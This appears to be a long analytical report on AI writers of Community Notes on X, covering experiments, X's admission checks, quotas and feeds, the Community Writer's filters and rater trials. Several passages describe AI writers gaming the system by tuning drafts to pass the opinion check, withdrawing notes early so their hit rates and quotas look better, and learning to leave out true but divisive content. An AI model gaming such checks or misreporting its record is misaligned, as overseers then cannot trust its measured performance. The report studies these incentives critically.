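Costabile and colleagues emphasise that the agents were more accurate and more consistent than people, but the advantage in accuracy is smaller than this may suggest. The best group of agents got 67 of the 70 statements right, and the people got 62. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because the statements dated from 2022 and professional fact-checkers had already ruled on them.

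The comparison between individuals and groups seems more important. A group of people did about 17 percentage points better than its typical member, because people make different mistakes and many cancel out. A group of agents did hardly better than a single agent. Ten agents built on one model mostly make the same mistakes, so the other nine add little evidence.

The agents' assigned politics made little difference either. With Llama, agents with a Democratic profile were right 90.5% of the time and those with a Republican profile 95.2%, and the study found no statistically significant difference by party for any of the models. This comparison doesn't directly test whether agents split along party lines over the same statement, but agreement was close to 0.9, so very little disagreement could be due to party.

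Costabile and colleagues see this consistency as a possible strength for ordinary fact-checking, but it is a serious defect for bridging. If "Democratic" and "Republican" agents both approve a note because they run on the same model, the formula would count one model's output as consensus across the political divide.

Larger models might imitate raters better, and the researchers suggest trying different prompts and settings. A model trained on real ratings, as in Supernotes, should also do better, because its training data shows how raters actually split. A good test would be to predict the ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning raters separately, on notes written after the training data ends, and compare the predictions with each side's actual ratings. Outside researchers could run this test on X's published ratings.

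Models can also misjudge quality when they aren't imitating a person. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, score notes by comparing them with the human note that X had shown. On posts where both GitSearch and the simplified Supernotes could produce a note, it scored their helpfulness at 3.22 and 3.13 out of 5, which is not a significant difference. But the human evaluators preferred GitSearch in 81% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues think that scoring notes against a single reference undervalues good notes that use different wording or sources.

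### Using predicted ratings as a training reward

Supernotes uses predicted ratings to select a finished draft. Li and colleagues propose also using them to train the model that writes the drafts, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts a standard technique in which a company pays people to compare pairs of answers, trains a model to predict which answers they prefer, and then trains a chatbot to produce answers that the model predicts people will prefer.

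The community version would replace the paid comparisons with ratings from everyone in the programme. The writing model drafts a note, a second model predicts how different types of rater would rate it, and the bridging formula turns those predictions into an expected helpfulness score. Training uses that score as the reward, making the writing model more likely to produce drafts like the high-scoring ones. After many rounds, the writing model would have learned to write notes that appeal to both sides, without anyone having rated its practice drafts.

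*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which trains models on citations by having them predict which of two papers was better received. In that method, more citations count as a better reception, whoever they come from, whereas Li and colleagues' reward depends on approval from people who usually disagree.

Li and colleagues worry that notes would become uniform because a writer trained only to maximise this reward would quickly settle on something safe and bland. Suppose a note says that a photograph shows a different city in 2019, and 70% of raters on each side would find it helpful. The writer could add a true sentence saying that the senator who posted the photograph had already been corrected about it once. The share who find the note helpful would then rise to 80% among the senator's opponents and fall to 50% among the senator's supporters.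 In the simplified setting used earlier, where the score is the midpoint between the two sides, the note's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.65. The writer would therefore learn to leave the sentence out, even though some readers would consider it the most useful part.

Bridging is supposed to do some of this. The sentence about the senator could easily read as point-scoring, and a volunteer who wanted the note to be shown might leave it out too. But volunteers make this choice in many different ways, while training pushes one model towards whatever works best on average across its notes. Once the model stops producing other kinds of notes, raters never see them, so the system collects no new evidence on whether people would have liked them.

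To counter this, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding models for novel styles, framings or lines of research as well as for their notes' predicted scores, and having them learn from examples that people wrote. They also suggest letting raters explain their objections in their own words, which would give the model more information than a low score does. If many notes on a post are nearly identical, software could group them and show raters a small, varied selection.

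These are ideas for research, and the paper reports no experiments on them. The novelty reward would not solve the bigger problem, because a false note can be both novel and popular. Li and colleagues mention training models to verify sources automatically while they write. That could help, but if predicted approval remains the reward, the model will learn to verify sources only as far as this raises the scores from raters or the model that imitates them. Training for accuracy would need information about accuracy from outside the ratings, such as expert checks on a sample of notes.

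The idea is no longer hypothetical, since past ratings already shape the Community Writer's drafting model, as Miller and colleagues describe.

### Whether an AI label changes trust

If people distrust AI, the label that raters see on AI-written notes could lower the notes' ratings regardless of quality. The effect would depend on whether both political sides reacted the same way. If the label reduced approval by ten percentage points on both sides, the note's score in the simplified setting would fall by 0.10. If it did so on only one side, the score would fall by 0.05 and the note would also start to look partisan.

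Two of the experiments tested labels, and neither found a large effect. Zhou and colleagues told some survey participants whether a person or an AI had written the correction, and told others nothing about its source. Disclosure made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the correction or whether they intended to share the post. Participants who did not know the source were slightly better at recognising that the post was misleading (4.7 against 4.4 on the seven-point scale), mostly with the weaker corrections. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research found a bias against messages labelled as AI-made. Their own result suggests that the label may matter less when the correction is good.

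This compares telling people the source with not telling them. It groups the labels "written by a person" and "written by AI" together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label.

Mohammadi and Yasseri compared the AI and human labels directly, though on feedback about a note, not the note itself. GPT-4 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told about half of the writers that it came from a human expert, and had everyone wait two and a half minutes to make this believable. Writers took up the feedback to almost the same extent under both labels. For argumentative feedback on posts from the opposing party, the similarity between the feedback and the revised note was 0.78 with the AI label and 0.76 with the human one, a difference well within chance. The label made no significant difference on posts from the writer's own party either.

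That is some evidence that party loyalty and the AI label do not interact strongly. But Mohammadi and Yasseri compared posts from the writer's own party with posts from the other party, and did not report whether Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to the label. Zhou and colleagues' main results do not separate the parties either. So these experiments leave largely untested whether the label puts off raters on one side only, which is the possibility that matters most for bridging.

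### Paid participants and volunteer raters

The people in these experiments differ from X's raters in ways that could change the results. Mohammadi and Yasseri acknowledge that contributors to community notes are volunteers, often with strong political commitments, while their participants were paid. Regular contributors also develop habits, such as abbreviating "no note needed" to "NNN".

More importantly, a paid participant rates whatever the researcher assigns. On X, raters mostly choose which notes to rate, so a note's wording and subject affect who rates it as well as how they rate it. An experiment with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans removes this effect. It also gives every note enough ratings and excludes organised campaigns to vote a note down.

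The choice of posts also makes the task easier. Every post in Zhou and colleagues' test already had a high-scoring note, and every post in the GitSearch test had a note that X had shown. These posts were unusual because divided raters had agreed on a note, or come close. The experiments show that a model can often improve on a successful note. They provide much less evidence about whether it can succeed on posts where volunteers' notes failed, which is where more notes would help most.

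Predicted ratings are also limited because they are based on past ratings. A model trained on ratings of human notes has little information about how people will react once half the notes they see are written by a model. Raters might tire of a uniform style, stop checking links because the notes usually look sound, or become more suspicious after a few conspicuous mistakes. The model can learn about such changes only after people have begun to rate differently, and by then it may have discarded many drafts based on outdated predictions.

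Good results offline have not carried over straightforwardly to X. In a field trial by Li and Bakker, X showed 13.1% of the AI-written notes and 18.0% of the human-written ones, although the AI notes arrived later and so had less chance to collect ratings.

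## How AI writers operate on X: admission, quotas, filters and deletion

In the offline experiments, people judged whatever notes the researchers gave them. On X, an AI writer has to pass an entry test before raters see its work, chooses from posts that X supplies, and has a daily quota that depends on how its earlier notes did. The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, also discards most of its own drafts. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from Miller and colleagues, who run both the interface for AI writers and the Community Writer and so have a stake in both looking good. But they have published the Community Writer's code and prompts, and they paused changes to the system from 2 to 29 June 2026 so that their figures would describe a single version.

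### Admission

A new AI writer begins by submitting notes that raters do not see. X admits it once its 50 most recent notes pass three checks:

- Links. At least 95% of the notes must have links that lead to a working page, so two of the 50 can fail.
- Abuse. A classifier trained on human-written notes must clear at least 98% of them of harassment and abuse, so one can fail.
- Opinion. A small language model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 15 of the 50 must score above a level that 80% of shown notes exceed. No more than 15 can score below a level that 95% of shown notes exceed.

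None of these checks tests whether a note is true. The link check confirms that a page loads, but not that it supports the note. ClaimOpinion learned from the reasons raters gave for their ratings and from which notes X ended up showing. Writers can score a draft with it before submitting, so a developer can adjust a writer to score well on the test.

The test isn't very hard to pass. Of the 65 accounts that started it, 13 never submitted 50 notes and five failed the ClaimOpinion check. The other 47 passed, although 15 of them never published anything. The quota has much more influence than the test on which AI writers can operate at scale.

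### Feeds

X sorts posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled a problem with each post. It also considers whether a requester's earlier requests led to helpful notes.

| Feed | Signal from users | Posts per day | Median age of post | What the writer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, with the strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | Admission |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 100 notes written, a hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% of notes rejected |
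| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | Same as Large |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as asking Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | Same as Large, plus at least 100 more shown than rejected notes in 90 days |

A post usually enters the XXL feed first and reaches the smaller feeds as requests accumulate. New writers therefore get the posts most likely to earn a note that is shown, but later. Most reposting happens early, so much of the spread of a typical post in the Small feed has already happened. Writers with a good record can work on posts several hours newer.

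The XXL feed included 73.4% of the posts on which a human contributor wrote a note that was shown, compared with 24.3% for the Small feed. So even the most successful AI writers never receive about a quarter of these posts.

### The quota

The quota depends mainly on the hit rate, which is the number of shown notes minus rejected notes, divided by all notes counted. Suppose an AI writer has submitted 100 notes. If X showed 16, raters rejected 4 and 80 are undecided, the writer's hit rate is (16 − 4) / 100, or 12%.

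A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200 and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The quota rises in a straight line between these points, so a writer with a hit rate of 12% can submit 110. A writer's quota also can't exceed five times its average daily output over the past month, unless that cap would put the quota below the usual minimum of five.

X calculates the hit rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose quota for writing on posts that few people see. If the example writer submitted all 100 notes within 14 days and 40 of the undecided ones had fewer than ten ratings, its 14-day hit rate would be 12 / 60, or 20%, and its quota could rise from 110 to 500.

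X quickly cuts the daily quota of a writer whose notes are rejected. If raters rejected at least three of the writer's last five notes that got a verdict, the quota drops to five notes a day. If they rejected at least eight of the last ten, it drops to two.

By this measure, AI writers have to do much better than people. Among human-written notes that had a verdict or at least ten ratings, X showed 10.4% and raters rejected 9.0%, which implies a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would normally get the minimum of five notes a day and could use only the Small feed. To be what X calls a top writer, a person needs a lifetime hit rate of 4% and at least ten more notes shown than rejected. Only 3.5% of active human writers qualify, and a 4% hit rate would still be too low for an AI writer to use the Large feed.

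The quota applies to each account, however, and one operator can run several. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day in June, which would require at least three accounts at the maximum quota. It may have needed more, since X's developer documentation lists a separate limit of 250 requests a day for submitting notes.

The formula also gives writers a reason to avoid contested posts. A writer with 20 shown notes out of 100, none rejected, has a quota of 500. Suppose it writes 50 more notes on divisive subjects, and X shows five of them while the other 45 get plenty of ratings but no consensus. Readers gain five notes on subjects where notes are scarce, but the writer's hit rate falls to 25 / 150, or 16.7%, and its quota falls to 300, even if all 45 undecided notes are accurate.

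### How the Community Writer chooses posts

The Community Writer draws on all four feeds. Its first filter, the Notable Post Model, is a small neural network that estimates whether a post will get a shown note from any writer. It uses the post's text, language and age, how many people have viewed, liked or shared it, and how earlier notes on the same account have done. It doesn't investigate the claim. Among other things, it removes posts that too few people will see for a note to collect ten ratings.

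The table below shows how posts moved through the system in June. Some posts appear in more than one feed. Once the Community Writer has submitted a note for a post, it drafts another only as a revision.

| Feed | Posts | Passed the Notable Post Model | Drafted a note | Submitted a note | Note shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
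| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

The system doesn't use the Notable Post Model on the Small feed, but on the XXL feed the model removes about five posts in six. Miller and colleagues estimate that the XXL feed covered 73.4% of the posts with a successful human note before this filter and 55.8% after it. The model thus removed about a quarter of the posts in that feed that had successful human notes, though the Community Writer could still pick some of them up later from a smaller feed.

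Training may also reinforce the model's own choices about which posts to attempt. Its developers label each training post by whether any note was shown on it. If the Community Writer skips a post and no volunteer writes a successful note, the post is labeled as not worth attempting, even if a good note would have succeeded.

### Drafts and rejectors

Two language models research each remaining post and draft notes in parallel. Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model, has detailed instructions to consider whether the post is misleading and whether readers would value a correction, and to make its notes convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. The other model, CN Grok, has a shorter prompt because X's team trained it further on what people previously found helpful. Its prompt also lists the sources users suggested most often when requesting a note. Both models can search the web and X, examine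 images and video, and decline to write a note.

Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model. The drafts then go through filters that Miller and colleagues call rejectors.

The Helpfulness Rejector is another customised Grok model, trained to predict whether X will show the note. It is a stand-in rater like the one in Supernotes, but its predictions now determine which notes real raters see. The system requires a more favourable prediction for notes on posts from the larger feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note.

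The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 most recent shown notes and its 100 most recent failed notes, which raters rejected or the system withdrew because of their ratings. It is instructed to reject a draft only if the draft repeats a specific, identifiable mistake.

The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to checking accuracy. For posts with images or video, it compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked sources. If a note claims that a photograph is old, for example, the source has to contain the same photograph. If a draft fails the first check, the system repeats the check three times and accepts the draft only if it passes all three.

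Suppose the check passes 80% of sound drafts and 20% of unsound ones, and its errors are independent. The repeat checks in the second chance would then raise the share of sound drafts that get through from 80% to about 90%, but the share of unsound ones only from 20% to 20.6%. The benefit would be smaller if the model tends to misread the same screenshot the same way each time.

If drafts from both models survive, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it can also submit Grok 4.20's draft.

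### Second attempts and withdrawn notes

The Community Writer processes some posts more than once. If it first processed a post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later, when users may have suggested sources. If it has submitted a note that X is not yet showing, it drafts a revision after one hour and again after three. A Revision Rejector drops revisions that lack a significant change from the original, such as better evidence or the removal of a mistake.

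These second attempts accounted for under 4% of the Community Writer's successes in June. The system drafted revisions 35,993 times and submitted them 1,363 times, leading to 78 shown notes. Retries led to another 58.

The Deletion Model, by contrast, acts on notes that raters are already rating. Every 60 seconds, the Community Writer collects the latest ratings of its notes, including the reasons raters chose. X supplies these as separate counts for raters on the negative side of the viewpoint line, in the middle and on the positive side. The Deletion Model uses the counts to predict whether X will eventually show the note, and the system withdraws the note if that is unlikely enough. It can do so after three or four ratings if the model is highly confident, and requires less confidence from the fifth rating onwards.

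A note generally needs five ratings to be rejected and ten to be shown, so the system can withdraw it before raters could have reached either outcome. The split by viewpoint helps the model distinguish a note that one side dislikes from a note that nobody likes, but three ratings are still very few. If 70% of all potential raters would mark a note helpful and raters arrive at random, there is a 2.7% chance that the first three all mark it not helpful. When Miller and colleagues tested the model, its predictions improved as ratings accumulated, which is why the system requires more confidence at the start.

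Withdrawing a false note quickly saves raters' time and gives fewer people the chance to copy it, though one screenshot is enough to spread it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-written note from October 2025 that wrongly claimed an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz published a post based on it, which he later deleted.

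Withdrawal also protects a writer's quota, because the hit-rate formula subtracts only rejected notes. Withdrawn notes still count toward the total. If the writer with 16 shown and 4 rejected notes had withdrawn those four in time, its hit rate would have been 16% instead of 12%, and its quota 260 notes a day instead of 110. Only writers that meet the XXL feed's requirement of 100 more shown than rejected notes can get real-time ratings, so new writers cannot protect their quotas this way.

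### Results in June 2026

The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes. Its notes received 55% of all views of shown notes but only 22% of contributors' ratings. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else had a note that was not withdrawn, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, or 95% when compared only with notes by other AI writers.

DiResta calculates that X shows about 9% of the Community Writer's notes once withdrawn notes are included. That rate is similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues get a more favourable result by counting only notes that had a verdict, had enough ratings for one or had been withdrawn. On that measure, the Community Writer had the highest share of shown notes, although its lead over other AI writers was only just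 statistically significant (p = 0.037).

But the Community Writer worked on harder posts. More than half of its submissions came from the XL and XXL feeds, while other AI writers took 95% of their posts from the Small and Large feeds. It still matched their success rate, which suggests that its filters are good at predicting approval. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they compared it with all other AI writers as one group and did not adjust for differences in cost or in the feeds each writer used.

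### What people decide and what models decide

Human raters still make the final decision on notes, but models now select most of what reaches them. The Community Writer submitted a note on 1.3% of the 682,889 posts in the XXL feed. Raters then judged those notes, though the system withdrew some of them after only a short time.

A single set of filters controls two-fifths of all proposed notes. Human writers also abandon drafts, and nobody regards that as taking a decision away from raters, but there are thousands of them and they apply different standards. Most of the filters select for predicted approval, so they will tend to drop an accurate note that divides raters and keep an inaccurate one that both sides would like, unless the Screenshot Rejector or the drafting models catch the error. If the Community Writer discards its draft, volunteers can still write a note on the post.

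Miller and colleagues reply that raters' attention is scarce and the filters conserve it. The numbers support this argument. Of people's ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for top human writers. Part of the gap may reflect the choice of subject, because a note on a bitterly contested post can attract hundreds of ratings without reaching consensus. Miller and colleagues also suggest that volunteers may stay longer if more of their ratings lead to a shown note, which is plausible, but they present no evidence for it.

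The filters greatly reduce raters' workload. In June, the Community Writer drafted a note but submitted nothing on about 165,000 occasions, not counting revisions. Submitting a note each time would have given raters roughly five times as many of its notes to judge. If X had eventually shown 2% of the extra notes, that would have added about 3,300 corrections, nearly doubling the Community Writer's total, but raters would have had to judge fifty notes for each one.

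Nobody outside X can tell whether 2% is too high or too low. Miller and colleagues test the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model separately, but not the rejectors, so their results do not show how many good drafts the rejectors discard. X could find out by submitting a random 1% of the discarded drafts. This would add about 1,650 notes over four weeks, increasing the Community Writer's submissions by 4%. X could also leave up a random sample of notes that the Deletion Model would withdraw. If people rated both samples, X would learn where its models misjudge notes, and experts could check whether the filters discard accurate notes more often than inaccurate ones.

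### Outside developers

Other AI writers filter their notes with different priorities. Nathan Young's team built the first AI writer to have a note shown to the public. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a system in which one model researches the post and Claude Sonnet 4 drafts the note, then reads the linked page to check that it supports the note. The team added stricter filters after submitting too many mediocre notes. One drops notes on rhetorical or sarcastic posts. Another favours notes that say what happened over notes that say something did not happen, because the model often made the second kind of claim after seeing only a few search results.

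Li and Bakker's writer was less selective than X's Community Writer. It dropped 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence, then drafted notes on the rest. X showed 13.1% of the notes from Li and Bakker's writer and 10.5% of the Community Writer's submissions from the Small feed. These rates aren't directly comparable because the periods and posts differ, but they raise the question of how much the Community Writer's extra filters achieve on posts that many users have already flagged.

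Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, built an AI writer that covers only American politics and publishes a log of its decisions. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan expects it to have a low helpfulness rating because of its subject. The writer discards any note in which the drafting model typed a web address itself, and adds only links that came from a real search. X's quota could limit a writer like this to a few notes a day, even if they were careful and addressed important claims.

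Outsiders also have more trouble getting evidence. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so DiResta's bot has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. Election officials sometimes explain an incident on X, but an outside developer has to pay for access to those posts, while the Community Writer's models can search them freely. Much like the Community Writer, DiResta's bot uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check them, but DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

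## How raters on X judge AI notes compared with human notes

The best evidence on how X's raters judge AI notes comes from a trial that Li and Bakker ran with their own AI writer. From 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, it submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on about half of those posts. These AI and human notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The AI writer used a Grok model to search the web and X, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. It had no access to other notes on the post, so it couldn't borrow from them. Li and Bakker left other AI writers' notes out of the comparison. They were testing their own system, but X's ordinary raters judged the notes, and the prompts are public. The main limitation is that they tested only one writer, built on a small model from 2025.

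### Late notes and few ratings

On the measure that matters most to X, the human notes did better.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Median time until shown | 7.4 hours | 5.9 hours |

But the AI writer started later, because X gave it a post only after enough users had flagged the post as misleading, while volunteers could write a note as soon as they saw a post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first, which gave them more time to collect the ten or so ratings that a note usually needs to be shown. About 30% of the AI notes got fewer than ten ratings, compared with 14% of the human notes. Among notes with at least ten, X showed 18.7% of the AI notes and 20.9% of the human notes, so the gap shrinks from five percentage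 points to about two.

The gap disappears among notes with at least 30 ratings (27.9% against 27.0%). That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because more people see and rate a note once X shows it. The 30-rating minimum therefore favours notes that had already succeeded.

A better check is to compare AI and human notes written on the same post at about the same time. Li and Bakker found 190 AI notes that had a human note written within an hour of them. The two groups received similar numbers of ratings, and X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters rejected 2.1% of the AI notes and 6.1% of the human notes. Only 12% of the AI notes had such a match, and these were on posts that users had flagged quickly, so they may not be typical.

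The unadjusted figure, 13.1%, is the right measure of how often this AI writer put a note in front of readers, since lateness was part of how it operated. The figures adjusted for timing are more useful for judging how well a model writes. They suggest that raters reject the AI writer's notes much less often than human notes, but that X shows the two about equally often.

### Approval from left, centre and right

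Li and Bakker got around the timing problem by using individual ratings as their main evidence. A note with 20 ratings and a note with 200 can both contribute to an estimate of how much raters like AI notes, even if only one has had a fair chance of being shown. The result hardly changed when they adjusted for how long after a note's submission each rating came.

They divided raters into three groups using the rater factor and calculated the share of each group's ratings that marked the average note helpful. They also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences in rater leniency and note quality. The model predicts ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.10 is roughly ten percentage points.

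| Raters | AI notes marked helpful | Human notes marked helpful | Difference in points | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 | 0.012 |

According to the abstract, AI notes get more positive ratings than human notes from raters across different political viewpoints. The simple averages support this for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. The model also supports it for left-leaning and neutral raters, but the advantage it estimates among right-leaning raters is so small that it is probably indistinguishable from zero.

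The two methods probably give different results because the averages count every note equally and ignore who rated it. If lenient right-leaning raters were more likely to rate AI notes, the averages would overstate how much right-leaning raters in general preferred them. The model corrects for that, and its estimate of the difference between the two sides also depends more on heavily rated notes, which are often contested.

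The paper's main model uses each rater's exact position instead of three groups. If x is the rater factor, negative on the left and positive on the right, the advantage of AI notes is:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

The last term makes the advantage shrink towards both extremes, and the middle term makes it shrink faster on the right. The advantage peaks at about 0.11 slightly left of centre and reaches zero at about +0.55 on the right and at −1.0 on the left. The paper also reports two alternative models. One allows for differences between posts instead of between notes, and the other is an ordinary regression with wider margins of error because the same notes and raters appear many times.

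| Rater factor | Main model | Allowing for posts instead of notes | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| −0.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| +0.5 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| +1.0 | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

In both alternatives, raters at +0.5 already prefer human notes slightly. The figures for the extremes are less reliable because they assume that AI notes' advantage follows this curve. But in every version, the advantage is near zero or below for a firmly right-leaning rater. Li and Bakker do say in the body of the paper that the advantage falls more steeply on the right.

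The formula for the helpfulness score can still reward notes like these. In the simplified setting used earlier, where a note's score is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, the averages in the table give AI notes 0.76 and human notes 0.68. A writer can therefore get a higher score by pleasing the left much more and the right a little more. The AI notes are also further from the centre on average, with a gap of 6.4 points between the two sides' approval rates, compared with 0.6 for human notes. Individual human notes can be very partisan, but the average gap is small because they lean in both directions and largely cancel out, while the AI writer's notes lean slightly left.

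Several things could cause this lean. Right-leaning raters may react worse to the AI label, an effect the offline experiments did not test. They may also trust the cited outlets less, even though the writer's instructions asked for sources from across the political spectrum. The human notes could also contribute, because volunteers on X can write notes arguing that a post needs no correction, and the trial's filters did not remove them. People who agree with a post will tend to like such notes, so if many of the posts came from right-leaning accounts, these notes would raise right-leaning raters' approval of human notes.

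### The same raters on the same posts

For their second method, Li and Bakker recalculated each note's helpfulness score using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. This restriction removed differences in who rated which note and left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts.

The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to be shown. With only about eight ratings per note, hardly any note could reach that level. Under the recalculated scores, 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes would have been shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

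This method doesn't remove the effect of reading one note before another, and Li and Bakker could not tell which note people read first. If people usually read the human note first, the AI note may have seemed more convincing or less necessary.

When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. When they rated the two differently, they preferred the AI note only slightly more often than the human note (54.4% of cases).

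In the notes' actual scores on X, AI notes also beat human notes about half the time. Across 1,020 pairs of notes on the same post, the AI note scored higher 52.3% of the time. Each human note makes a separate pair, so a post with six human notes counts six times. When every post counts equally, the AI note scored higher 46.4% of the time, with a margin of error from 42.8% to 50.1%. The AI writer seems to have done best on posts that attracted many human notes, some of which were probably poor.

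De and colleagues cite the trial as early evidence that AI writers can outperform the average human writer. The AI writer did have a higher hit rate (12.0%) than 85% of human writers, and than 79% of those with at least 30 notes. But many of the human writers it beat were writing on posts where notes rarely succeed. Human notes on the posts in the trial had a hit rate of 13.9%, slightly above the AI writer's.

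### Where the AI writer did best

Li and Bakker also estimated the advantage by subject. These figures are for raters at the centre of the political line, so they overstate how much AI notes appeal to the right.

| Subject of the post | AI advantage among centrist raters |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.170 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.145 |
| Politics and elections | 0.113 |
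| Wars and international conflicts | 0.074 |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 0.070 |
| AI-generated content | 0.031 |

The AI writer did well on subjects where a search turns up an authoritative answer. Its advantage on AI-generated content was too small to distinguish from chance, and Li and Bakker point out that the writer had no reverse image search or tool for detecting AI-made pictures. It did slightly better on text-only posts than on posts with video. These analyses were exploratory and used small groups, so the exact order of the subjects means little.

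### The platform-wide figures

The R Street Institute compared all AI and human notes on X from September 2025 to 23 March 2026, and its results are much more favourable to AI. X showed 18.0% of 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of about 392,000 human notes. Raters rejected 2.3% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes. Of the notes that were either shown or rejected, X showed 88.8% of those written by AI and 68.5% of those written by humans.

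The institute concludes that AI notes are better, and quality probably explains some of the difference in display rates, but most of it may come from the choice of posts, since only the AI writers were limited to flagged ones. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's trial, X showed 18.0% of the human notes, which is twice the human rate across the platform and the same as the institute's figure for AI. The match is partly a coincidence, because the dates differ and Li and Bakker's AI writer had already skipped posts it had classified as not needing a note. Still, it suggests that volunteers do about as well as AI writers on the same kind of post.

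In Li and Bakker's trial, where AI and human writers wrote notes on the same posts, X showed 92% of the AI notes that got a verdict and 81% of the human ones. That 11-point gap is about half the 20-point gap the institute found across the platform, and it remains mainly because raters reject so few AI notes.

The human total also includes notes that don't try to correct anything. In the R Street Institute's data, all AI notes labelled the post as misleading, but only 82.4% of human notes did. Many of the other human notes presumably defend the post. If X had shown none of that remaining 17.6%, leaving them out would raise the human display rate from 8.9% to 10.8%.

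Some of the "human" notes are also automated. Both the institute and *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, an online tracker of shown notes, count a writer as AI only if it enrolled through X's official interface. The tracker puts collaborative notes in a separate group and counts everything else as human. Yet CJR found that Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, an account outside the interface, had written over 50,000 notes in a year, systematically warning users about deceptive websites. At that pace, it would have written about 29,000 notes in the institute's seven months, or 7% of the human total. Removing this account's notes and the notes that don't call the post misleading could raise the human rate to about 12% at most, even if X had shown none of the removed notes. That still leaves a gap of six points, so neither problem matters as much as the choice of posts.

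### Notes that AI writers withdraw

An AI writer can also improve its apparent record by withdrawing notes. Suppose it submits 100 notes. If it withdrew none, X would show 16, raters would reject 8 and 76 would stay undecided. X would then have shown 16% of all the notes and 67% of those that got a verdict. Suppose the writer instead withdraws 40 notes after a few bad ratings, including 7 of the 8 that raters would have rejected and 33 that would have stayed undecided. An analyst who leaves out withdrawn notes will find that X showed 27% of the writer's notes and 94% of those with a verdict, even though the writer submitted the same notes.

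It is unclear how much this affected the R Street Institute's figures, because the institute doesn't mention withdrawn notes in its list of limitations. The effect could be large for later data. DiResta's figure for the Community Writer is about 9% with withdrawn notes included, almost the same as the institute's figure for people.

### Differences between AI writers

In November 2025, when eight accounts were using the official interface, CJR reported a more cautious conclusion than the institute's. Among notes that had a rating, people seemed to judge AI notes helpful about as often as human ones. CJR gives no percentages for this comparison, and more than three-quarters of the notes were still unrated, so it is a weaker source than the institute's later count. CJR also found that raters approved some AI writers' notes much more often than others'.

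The institute found the same variation. For each of the seven most productive AI writers, more than 86% of verdicts were favourable, but for two small ones the figures were only 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average. An average for AI notes therefore mostly reflects the results of a few large accounts.

In autumn 2025, X showed a smaller share of the leading AI writer's notes than of the two leading human writers' notes. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* reports that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes since 1 September, of which X had shown 174, or 15%. The two people with the next most shown notes had 24% and 29% of their notes shown, but each had written fewer than 450.

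Keith Coleman of X argues in Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number that appear on X. But that growth seems to come from AI writers submitting more notes. In the R Street Institute's data, monthly AI output rose from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026, while the share that X showed stayed between about 17% and 20% from October onwards, so raters did not come to like AI notes more. Still, AI writers deserve credit for maintaining that rate while the number of notes rose so quickly.

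### Undecided notes and the "firm reject" label

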